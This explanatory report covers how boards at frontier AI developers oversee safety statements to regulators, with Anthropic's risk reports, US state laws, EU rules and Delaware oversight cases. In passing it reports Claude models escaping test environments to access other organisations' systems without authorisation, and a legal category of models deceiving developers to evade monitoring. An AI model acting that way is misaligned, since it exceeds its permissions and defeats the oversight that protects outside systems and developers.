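# How boards of directors oversee the safety statements that frontier AI developers make to regulators

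## What a frontier developer tells regulators and what its board does

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies now give governments written statements about how dangerous their models are, which safeguards they use and whether they have followed their own rules. Laws such as California's SB 53 require some of these statements, and companies volunteer others. A safety representation is any such statement of fact, judgement or commitment made to a regulator or other public authority. The company's executives write these representations. The board of directors, which oversees the executives and has final responsibility for the company, may have to say whether it stands behind them.

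Most safety representations rely on a safety framework, the developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The framework sets capability thresholds, which describe things a model might become able to do that would require stronger protection, such as helping a science graduate make a known biological weapon. Testers check whether a model has reached a threshold. In safeguard tests, they check whether the protections work, for example whether a filter still blocks questions about weapons when a determined user rephrases them. The developer then describes the results, risks and safeguards in a model report, which Anthropic calls a system card.

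### One claim on its way to a regulator

In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it treats its model Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities but not "CB-2" ones. CB stands for chemical and biological. CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist and CB-2 concerns new ones, so Anthropic is claiming that the model does not reach the company's threshold for new weapons of this kind.

How much a regulator learns from that depends on where the threshold lies. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, a model crosses it when it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom such a weapon now requires. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. With the model, that team could design and deploy a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred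 leading specialists. The threshold used to be lower, covering models that could "significantly help" such people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic accepts that its models may now do roughly that without meeting the new test. Anthropic (2026) changed the wording in May, explaining that the new version tracks the threat more closely. That may well be right, but someone who reads "threshold not crossed" in two successive statements will assume that the threshold has not changed.

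The evidence starts with people who try to get dangerous help from the model and experts who judge the results. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the CB-2 finding for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It judged that most of the finding depended on such sessions, in which the model failed to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. These are human judgements, and another panel might have disagreed. Testers also find only what they manage to draw out. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had skipped basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of many attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, and it had recorded the gap in an internal report. At this stage, the next person can still learn of all these doubts by reading the internal report.

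Every three to six months Anthropic gathers its findings on all publicly deployed models, and on some internal ones, into a Risk Report, and it has published the procedure for doing so. Its own experts assess the risks and write the draft, and colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. This process produces a rating such as "low" or "very low", which leaves out much of what was considered. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (the danger that its models pursue aims that nobody intended) from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that senior people had argued for both ratings. Outsiders could learn of the disagreement because Anthropic had one of its own models check the draft against internal messages and documents, and published the resulting review. The review began by acknowledging that a model is an odd judge of its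 maker's report on models like itself. It also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair and thought a fuller treatment worthwhile, but published the report without one.

The safety lead comes next. At Anthropic this is the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the policy and makes the judgement calls on what it means, including vague terms such as "functionally substitute". Even when the case is close, the officer decides yes or no.

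Anthropic's procedure has no separate step for lawyers, but its redaction rules reflect legal concerns. Anthropic may redact material to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, guard people's privacy or keep dangerous details from the public, and it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. In the August report it removed one incident entirely. The reviewing model rated that incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that an abstract version could have been included. Someone, usually a lawyer, also has to translate the policy into statutory terms, because it uses "catastrophic risk" in its everyday sense while statutes have their own definitions. The company therefore addresses its legal duties in separate documents, and Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the voluntary policy. Caveats in the scientists' document can easily be lost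 in this translation.

The report and the internal feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to develop or deploy the model. Doubts about the assessment are most expensive to act on at this stage, because the company might have to hold back a product.

People outside the company see only the final version of a statement and can do little except ask for more. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic in August about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. After the company replied, he wrote again to complain that it had released no logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. One of them was how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. This is Casar's account of the exchange. Some regulators can compel an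 answer, which a single congressman cannot, but they would still need to know what to ask.

### Directors, executives and committees

The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Management is the chief executive and the other executives, who run the company day to day. The two are distinct in law and in theory, but the same people often belong to both. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of a planned stock-market listing, names its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a director and its president, Daniela Amodei, as chair of the board.

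Boards have independent directors, who are not executives and have no material tie to the company or its management, so that someone can question the chief executive without questioning their own work. Boards also assign difficult subjects to committees, small groups of directors who study them more closely and report back to the full board. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story published by KSL, identifies them as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Unlike most companies, Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors.

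Narasimhan also runs a drug company. Independent directors usually have other work, and a board meets a few times a year. Its members cannot sit in on the tests, so they read what management gives them. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows an executive summary of about four pages and a chapter on misalignment that runs from page 17 to past page 80. A conscientious director could read the full report, but it is already management's summary of tests, logs and arguments, and the briefing for a board meeting is management's shorter summary of the report.

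Summaries also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and its users' behaviour all keep changing. Anthropic's August report came out on the 14th and covered the period to 15 July, so a director who read it at a quarterly meeting in October would have had information that was more than two months old.

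### Informed, overseeing, approving, attesting

Companies like to write that "the board reviewed" a safety document. The phrase could cover any of four quite different acts.

A board is *informed* when management tells it something. Anthropic's directors are normally informed about a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then promptly send it to the board and the Trust, along with their decision and the internal feedback. The feedback lets directors see what colleagues objected to, but they receive it after the decision is made, and the procedure does not require management to wait for their reply.

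*Overseeing* is an ongoing task in which directors decide what must reach them, ask questions, follow up on the answers and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's policy provides for some of this. The board gets a quarterly update on staff reports that the company may have broken its own rules, and prompt notice when such a report proves true and involves a material safety risk. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member receives it directly. A board can oversee well without voting on any safety statement, but receiving every update is not enough to count as oversight.

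If a board must *approve* a statement or a launch, it cannot go ahead without the board's consent. Anthropic requires both its board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that its own models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. The board also approves changes to the policy itself, after consulting the Trust. As a result, Anthropic's directors vote on how to define the threshold for novel weapons, but two executives ordinarily decide whether a model has crossed it.

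Other developers give their boards a different role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published policies, quotes one framework under which the board or its risk management committee makes "the final decisions on the matter". The framework scored 90 percent for that feature and 10 percent for its use of external auditors. As far as the framework shows, directors make these decisions without an independent audit.

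*Attesting* means signing a statement to outsiders that a named person or body stands behind a representation, and on what basis. The most familiar example is in financial reporting. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management assesses the company's controls over its accounts, and at many public companies an independent auditor has to verify them. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, argues for similar rules on critical AI safety controls. Outsiders are meant to rely on an attestation, whereas a board can keep its approval internal. A director might reasonably approve the Opus 5 claim as the best available judgement and still refuse to sign a statement that it is true.

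### Vouching for other people's work

A board that approves or attests to a safety statement lends its credibility to claims that it did not produce and often cannot check. The board chose the people who make these claims and sets their pay, so a director who doubts a safety statement is also doubting someone the board appointed. At Anthropic, some directors will also depend on executives for their seats. After the listing, a special share will give the seven co-founders, including the chief executive and the president, 50.1 percent of the vote on the directors whom the Trust does not elect.

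Even a well-informed reader may find the argument for a claim too weak. Anthropic's February Risk Report rated the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development as very low. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed that section with access to material that the public did not see. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. The rating may still be correct, but it took specialists with special access to make this criticism, and few boards have members who could have made it.

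The same February report contained a worse problem, which even careful reading would not have exposed. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that block exchanges about biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no one was alerted. Anthropic later had a model search the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the lapse raised the real-world risk. It nevertheless corrected its February rating for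 these weapons from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely.

Doubts that are dropped between the testers and the chief executive are at least on record somewhere, and a director may recover them by asking for the earlier drafts and dissenting comments. The risk from the contractor platforms was not on record, because the people writing the report had not thought of the platforms as a place where risk could arise. A director could have read every page and every comment, signed in good faith and been wrong. Only someone who examined the systems could have caught the omission. Brundage and colleagues argue on these grounds for outside auditors with deep access, who would give boards their full, unredacted findings.

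Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that meets the company's threshold for automating AI research. GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes that threshold as a very high bar. In other cases, the Trust may demand a review. The policy doesn't give the board that power, but it does give the board a right to be heard on the choice of reviewer. The Trust had not asked for a review when the August report came out.

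## Which safety statements are owed, to whom, and who must approve them

Frontier developers owe safety statements to California and the European Commission and, from January 2027, to New York and Illinois. Six AI companies have also made promises to the White House. The binding laws put almost every duty on the company and let it choose who approves its statements. Two voluntary documents, an EU code of practice and a White House accord of September 2026, set the clearest expectations for boards.

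### One template in three states

SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have adopted much of its wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026).

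All three laws cover companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall only on a *large frontier developer*, a company that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that California and Illinois set no minimum level of local activity, so a developer with few staff or customers there can't assume it is exempt.

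The laws also define *catastrophic risk* in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

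Companies' own thresholds don't match the statutory definition. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 has not reached its threshold for novel weapons, but the statutes also cover known weapons, and the finding doesn't establish how much the model helps with those. A board that accepts the finding still needs a separate assessment under the statutes.

### What the company must publish

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company and the internal governance that puts these measures into practice. SB 53 requires a description of how the company "approaches" these subjects. The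 New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them, so a framework of general principles might satisfy California's law but not New York's.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's rewording of its novel-weapons threshold would trigger this duty if it affected the framework the company publishes under the statute.

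The duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) start on different dates. DLA Piper gives 1 January 2027 as the law's general start date and 1 January 2028 for its audits. The Act also postpones the duty to have a framework until 2028.

The other public document is the transparency report, which corresponds to a company's model report or system card. A developer must publish it before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say to what extent outside evaluators took part, and describe the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all of this in an ordinary system card. Illinois also requires the summaries in machine-readable form.

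Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted material for five years. A director who approves a redacted report can therefore ask for the unredacted version.

### What only officials see

California, New York and Illinois also require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are normally due every quarter, according to Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the three laws. They go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois. In California, a company can choose another reasonable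 schedule by telling the office in writing, but New York and Illinois must agree to the change.

These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Journalists and outside researchers can scrutinize a system card, but they will probably never see an internal-use summary. If it leaves something out, only the company's own people and a few officials could notice. Boards therefore have good reason to review these filings at least as closely as the published ones.

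New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact people, not the model's dangers. The company must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the facts change materially or the model changes ownership. The form is routine, but a company without a current one may not operate in the state.

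Incident reports leave the least time for approval. California allows 15 days from the discovery of a *critical safety incident*. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that waits for its investigation to finish may miss the deadline. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The company can file an amended report later. A board that meets quarterly can't vote on any of these reports, so it has to decide in advance who may send them and when directors are told.

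The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the name suggests, because three of its four categories require actual harm. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third category is harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments had limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

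Many worrying events therefore fall outside the duty. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. The account gives no sign of death, injury or damage on the statutory scale, so Anthropic may not have had to report the cases to any of these states unless the models also deceived it in the way the laws describe.

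### False statements and honest mistakes

All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. The ban applies outside official filings too, so it could cover a blog post or an interview.

A statement is exempt from the ban if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a court found Anthropic's February rating for chemical and biological weapons materially misleading, the court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to publish the rating without checking the contractor platforms, where the filters were off. A board can help make a statement reasonable by asking what management checked before making it, and by making sure that someone does the checking.

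Leaving things out can also break the law. A large developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, report an incident, or follow its own framework. Even if everything in a transparency report is true, the report can be unlawful if it omits the results of the risk assessments.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, a company also owes $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information in a disclosure statement. Only the state's attorney general can sue over the main violations. The fines are small for these companies, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of a company that only just counts as large. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to the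 committee.

The ban may also discourage companies from speaking openly. A LessWrong discussion titled *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises the concern that a company can lower its legal risk by talking less about catastrophic risk. The concern seems plausible for interviews and voluntary posts. It applies less to the risk summaries, which a large developer must publish, although a company could still make them vague.

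### Directors and auditors in the state laws

None of the three laws requires a director or executive to sign or approve a safety statement. The California and Illinois laws mention directors only in requiring the company to share employees' internal safety disclosures with them at least quarterly. New York's amended text gives directors no role. Its new office can write rules and decides what the disclosure form must contain, and could conceivably use those powers to ask for a named executive's signature.

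A company can nevertheless bind its own board. Each law requires the framework to cover internal governance, and each penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its framework. If the published framework says that a board committee approves every deployment, skipping the committee becomes a violation. Anthropic's voluntary policy gives its board a vote on some Risk Reports, but a state could enforce that promise only if the company repeats it in the separate framework it keeps for legal compliance. Because a company can be penalised for breaking commitments in its framework, a cautious lawyer has a reason to promise as little as possible on the board's behalf.

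Of the three statutes, only Illinois's expressly requires a signature, that of an outside auditor. A large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor assesses internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff real authority over them, and the lead auditor signs to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The law doesn't require the report to go to the board, though it is hard to see how directors could oversee the company's response without reading it.

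Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the law's most significant departure from the California and New York laws. According to Akerman, those two states still lack a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that this date would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

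California took a softer approach on 9 September 2026, when its governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations will report to the state on their methods, funding and independence. The companion law, listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

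SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier, but it offers a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A board might want an audit for that reason, but the two laws do not change its approval duties.

### Europe: larger fines and a role for the board

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents without undue delay.

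Article 91 lets the Commission demand the company's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The people legally authorized to represent the company must supply the answer. A lawyer can do so on the company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for any such errors. The Act doesn't require a board vote, although in some companies those authorized representatives will be directors.

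Under Article 101, a company that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. The legal standard is fairly close to the American one, since an honest but careless statement can lead to a penalty under either, but the penalties differ enormously in size.

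The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it issued requests for information that month. The fine for a wrong answer depends on whether the request cites Article 91, so a company that receives one should check. Requests can arrive at any time, so a board can't rely on a filing calendar to learn of them.

Most large developers use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter turns the Act's broad duties into specific documents. A company that signs must give the Commission's AI Office its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. It must also send a model report by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. An initial report on a serious incident is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for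 a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The chapter also assigns oversight of systemic risk inside the company to "the management body in its supervisory function", which for an American company means the board, or to another suitable independent body. The Commission presumes that a company has met this part of the code if, among other things, it gives oversight to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to an independent council. Executives who run research or products are responsible for managing the risks, and another executive, who is not responsible for those activities, supports and monitors how they do it. Someone must also give the overseeing body assurance that the process is adequate. Management bodies must check whether the people with these responsibilities get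 enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The code gives the most detailed account of a board's job in any of these texts, and that job is to oversee the process. It doesn't require directors to vote on or sign each model report. A committee could comply by overseeing how management assesses risk and leaving the decision on a particular model to executives, much as Anthropic does.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements, but it has to demonstrate compliance another way and has not committed under the code to putting a board committee in charge.

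### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. It is voluntary and carries no penalty. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.
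2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The National Law Review makes a reasonable case for this arrangement. Banks and public companies already use something similar, so that management is not the only judge of its own controls. Regulators may not know enough to prescribe technical safeguards for AI, and such rules would quickly become outdated, whereas a requirement for working controls and independent tests could last. A board committee also brings in people outside management when a company has strong financial reasons to launch a model despite unresolved risks. The accord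 says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The same article identifies weaknesses in the accord, which does not define an independent auditor, set testing methods or require anyone to publish the results. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and no government agency supervises the process. The accord also does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. A company could formally satisfy the fourth layer even if its committee received alarming reports and accepted management's assurance that the problems were under control.

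Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement reported by CNA, and are to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by the same day. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by that date to review its compliance with the accord, according to the statement as quoted by Reuters.

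The order of these dates limits what the first committee meetings can achieve. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have a month to learn the company's systems, test them and report. The standards the committee would use to judge the controls could be as new as the meeting. At that point, directors can usefully ask what the auditor may see and when its first findings will arrive, but they would be unwise to tell anyone that the controls work.

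### False statements to the federal government

Even when a company participates voluntarily, 18 U.S.C. 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, or to conceal a material fact by a trick, scheme or device. Individuals normally face up to five years in prison, and companies face fines. The statement doesn't have to be sworn or signed, and an email to an agency can be enough. An honest mistake is not a crime under the statute, and silence alone usually isn't either, because courts generally look for a legal duty to disclose.

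Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 established a review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). Participation is voluntary, but an employee who knowingly gives federal reviewers false test results risks prosecution. Knowingly false statements to officials about a company's progress under the accord carry the same risk.

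The statute generally does not cover a report that goes only to a state agency. That could change if a state uses its power to accept a federal incident-reporting regime in place of its own, because the company would then report to federal officials. For Congress, the statute covers only administrative matters and authorised investigations or reviews. It may well not cover an answer to a single member who writes on his own initiative, as Congressman Casar appears to have done with Anthropic.

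### The inventory

No binding law in the table requires a board to approve a safety statement. Under the EU code and the accord, companies have agreed to organise oversight. The other duties in the table fall on the company, regardless of who speaks for it.

| Regime | What the company states, and to whom | When | Who signs | Board's role in the text | Penalty for a false or incomplete statement |
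|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and transparency reports to the public; internal-use summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | Framework review yearly; report by deployment; summaries normally quarterly; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Nobody specified | Receives employees' safety disclosures quarterly | Up to $1 million per violation |
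| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same types of document, plus a disclosure statement, with filings to an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but incidents in 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Nobody specified | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for an uncorrected disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 1 January 2027 | As in New York, plus an independent audit report from 2028; filings to the emergency management agency, with incident and audit reports also to the attorney general | Incidents in 72 hours; disclosure statement and audit yearly | Lead auditor signs the audit | Receives employees' safety disclosures quarterly | As in New York |
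| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing from developers; designated verifiers report to the state under SB 813 | Criteria for verifiers by 1 January 2028 | Nobody specified in SB 813 | None in SB 813 | Under SB 813, a verifier can lose its designation for misrepresentation |
| EU AI Act | Notification, incident reports and answers to information requests, to the Commission | Notification in two weeks; incidents without undue delay; answers by the deadline in the request | Legal representatives supply answers under Article 91 | None | For answers under Article 91, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
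| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Framework, model reports and incident reports to the AI Office | Framework within five business days of confirmation; model report by market launch; incidents in 2 to 15 days | Nobody specified | A board committee or other independent body oversees systemic risk | None of its own; the Act's fines still apply |
| White House accord | No specified filing; companies agreed to announce a process for internal controls | Internal team and auditor by 31 December 2026; committee aims to meet by 31 January 2027 | Executives signed the accord itself | Independent committee receives audit reports and ensures fixes | None |
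| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | No new statement; covers what people tell the federal government | Whenever they make the statement | No signature needed | None | Fines, and normally up to five years in prison, for knowing and willful falsehood |

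## What directors are legally answerable for

The penalties in the safety laws fall on the company. Directors answer for their own conduct mainly under the corporate law of the state where the company is incorporated. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that state is Delaware, as it is for roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026). Directors of Delaware companies owe the company a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which includes acting in good faith. The duty to oversee what the company does, including what it tells regulators, is part of loyalty. A director breaches this oversight duty only by acting in bad faith, so carelessness is not enough.

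Shareholders usually enforce this duty through a *derivative suit*, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholders must show that the board can't judge the matter fairly, for instance because most of its members face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Many suits fail on this point when the directors ask the judge to dismiss the case. In deciding whether to dismiss, the judge assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true. The Clovis and Boeing opinions below were written at this stage, so they describe unproven allegations, often drawn from the company's own records.

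### Two ways to breach the duty of oversight

The Caremark doctrine is named after a health-care company that paid about $250 million after a criminal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients. In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit against the company's directors. The court said directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for getting important information to them, and that only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable. It called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

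In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court set out the test that judges still use to decide whether directors have breached their duty of oversight. Directors breach it if they completely fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it. In practice, the second kind of breach usually means ignoring red flags, which are warnings of a violation or a serious failure of controls. Either way, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. AmSouth, the bank in that case, had paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. Its directors still won, because they had made an effort to prevent such failures by having a compliance programme and receiving reports on it.

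The next big change came with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a Delaware Supreme Court decision about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019) recounts that a 2015 listeria outbreak in the company's products killed three people, led to a total recall and pushed the company to the verge of bankruptcy. Shareholders alleged that no board committee handled food safety and that no rule required management to report on it. Managers briefed the board on operations and, according to JD Supra, decided for themselves whether to cover food safety. The court let the suit proceed. Where compliance is "essential and mission critical", a board needs its own way of learning about it and can't let management decide whether to report on it.

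The duty is therefore more demanding for "mission critical" matters, meaning a company's central legal and safety obligations. A general risk committee may not be enough if no one is required to tell it about the most important danger. The court in *Marchand* sent the case back to the lower court without finding that the directors had done anything wrong, and Troutman points out that it left open which compliance issues count as critical. The safety of AI models is a good candidate at a company that sells little besides its models, but the case is harder to make at Microsoft or Amazon, where frontier models are one business among many.

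### Clovis: the board saw the asterisk

Clovis Oncology had no products on sale and depended on a lung-cancer drug nicknamed Roci. Its trial's main measure of success was the share of patients whose tumours shrank meaningfully. According to the shareholders, the trial's rules counted a patient only if a second scan confirmed the shrinkage. Clovis was competing with the maker of a rival drug, Tagrisso, and management allegedly included unconfirmed cases to keep up.

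The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019) sets out what the directors allegedly saw at each stage. Several had run or financed drug companies, and one was a medical researcher who had led trials, so they were well placed to understand it.

| When | What the board's materials allegedly showed | What Clovis told others |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2014 | 58 percent, expected to improve as patients had second and third scans | 58 percent, to investors and in a press release |
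| November to December 2014 | A forecast of less than 60 percent and possibly less than 50 | 67 percent, in a press release |
| April 2015 | No group of patients above 53.3 percent, and some as low as 37.1 | 59 percent, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the next day |
| October to November 2015 | 46 percent, marked as a mix of confirmed and unconfirmed, beside a confirmed figure for Tagrisso | 28 to 34 percent confirmed, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); 60 percent, in a press release |

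In June 2015, Clovis's management gave the FDA a figure of 50 percent, allegedly without mentioning that it included unconfirmed cases. In July, all nine directors signed a prospectus that gave 60 percent, a week after management had received final data showing 42 percent. When Clovis published the confirmed figure in November, its shares fell 70 percent. It withdrew the drug the following May.

The judge doubted that the shareholders could show that a reporting system was missing, because a board committee was responsible for compliance with FDA rules and the directors discussed the trial at every meeting. But those discussions helped the shareholders' other claim, that the directors had ignored red flags. Some figures on the slides were labelled "unconfirmed", and the judge thought the slides should at least have led the directors to ask questions. He refused to dismiss this second claim.

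The directors had defenses that might have succeeded at trial. They argued that the clinical trial's rules were less clear than the shareholders claimed, and that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed cases in interim results. The judge also doubted that the shareholders could show that poor oversight had caused the loss, since the drug might not have worked. Clovis separately settled an investors' class action for $142 million in cash and shares, and paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $20 million. The chief executive and the former finance chief also paid penalties. None of these payments established that the board had breached its duty.

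For a frontier developer, the equivalent of the asterisk might be a note in the board's papers that testers had skipped a basic technique for drawing out a dangerous ability. If the model report then gave the result without the note, directors who had read both would be in much the same position as the Clovis board. A court might hesitate to assume that an AI company's directors understood the note, because the judge inferred that the Clovis directors understood the figures partly from their expertise. But arguing that they lacked expertise would be awkward for directors whose board claims to oversee safety.

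### Boeing: nothing on the agenda

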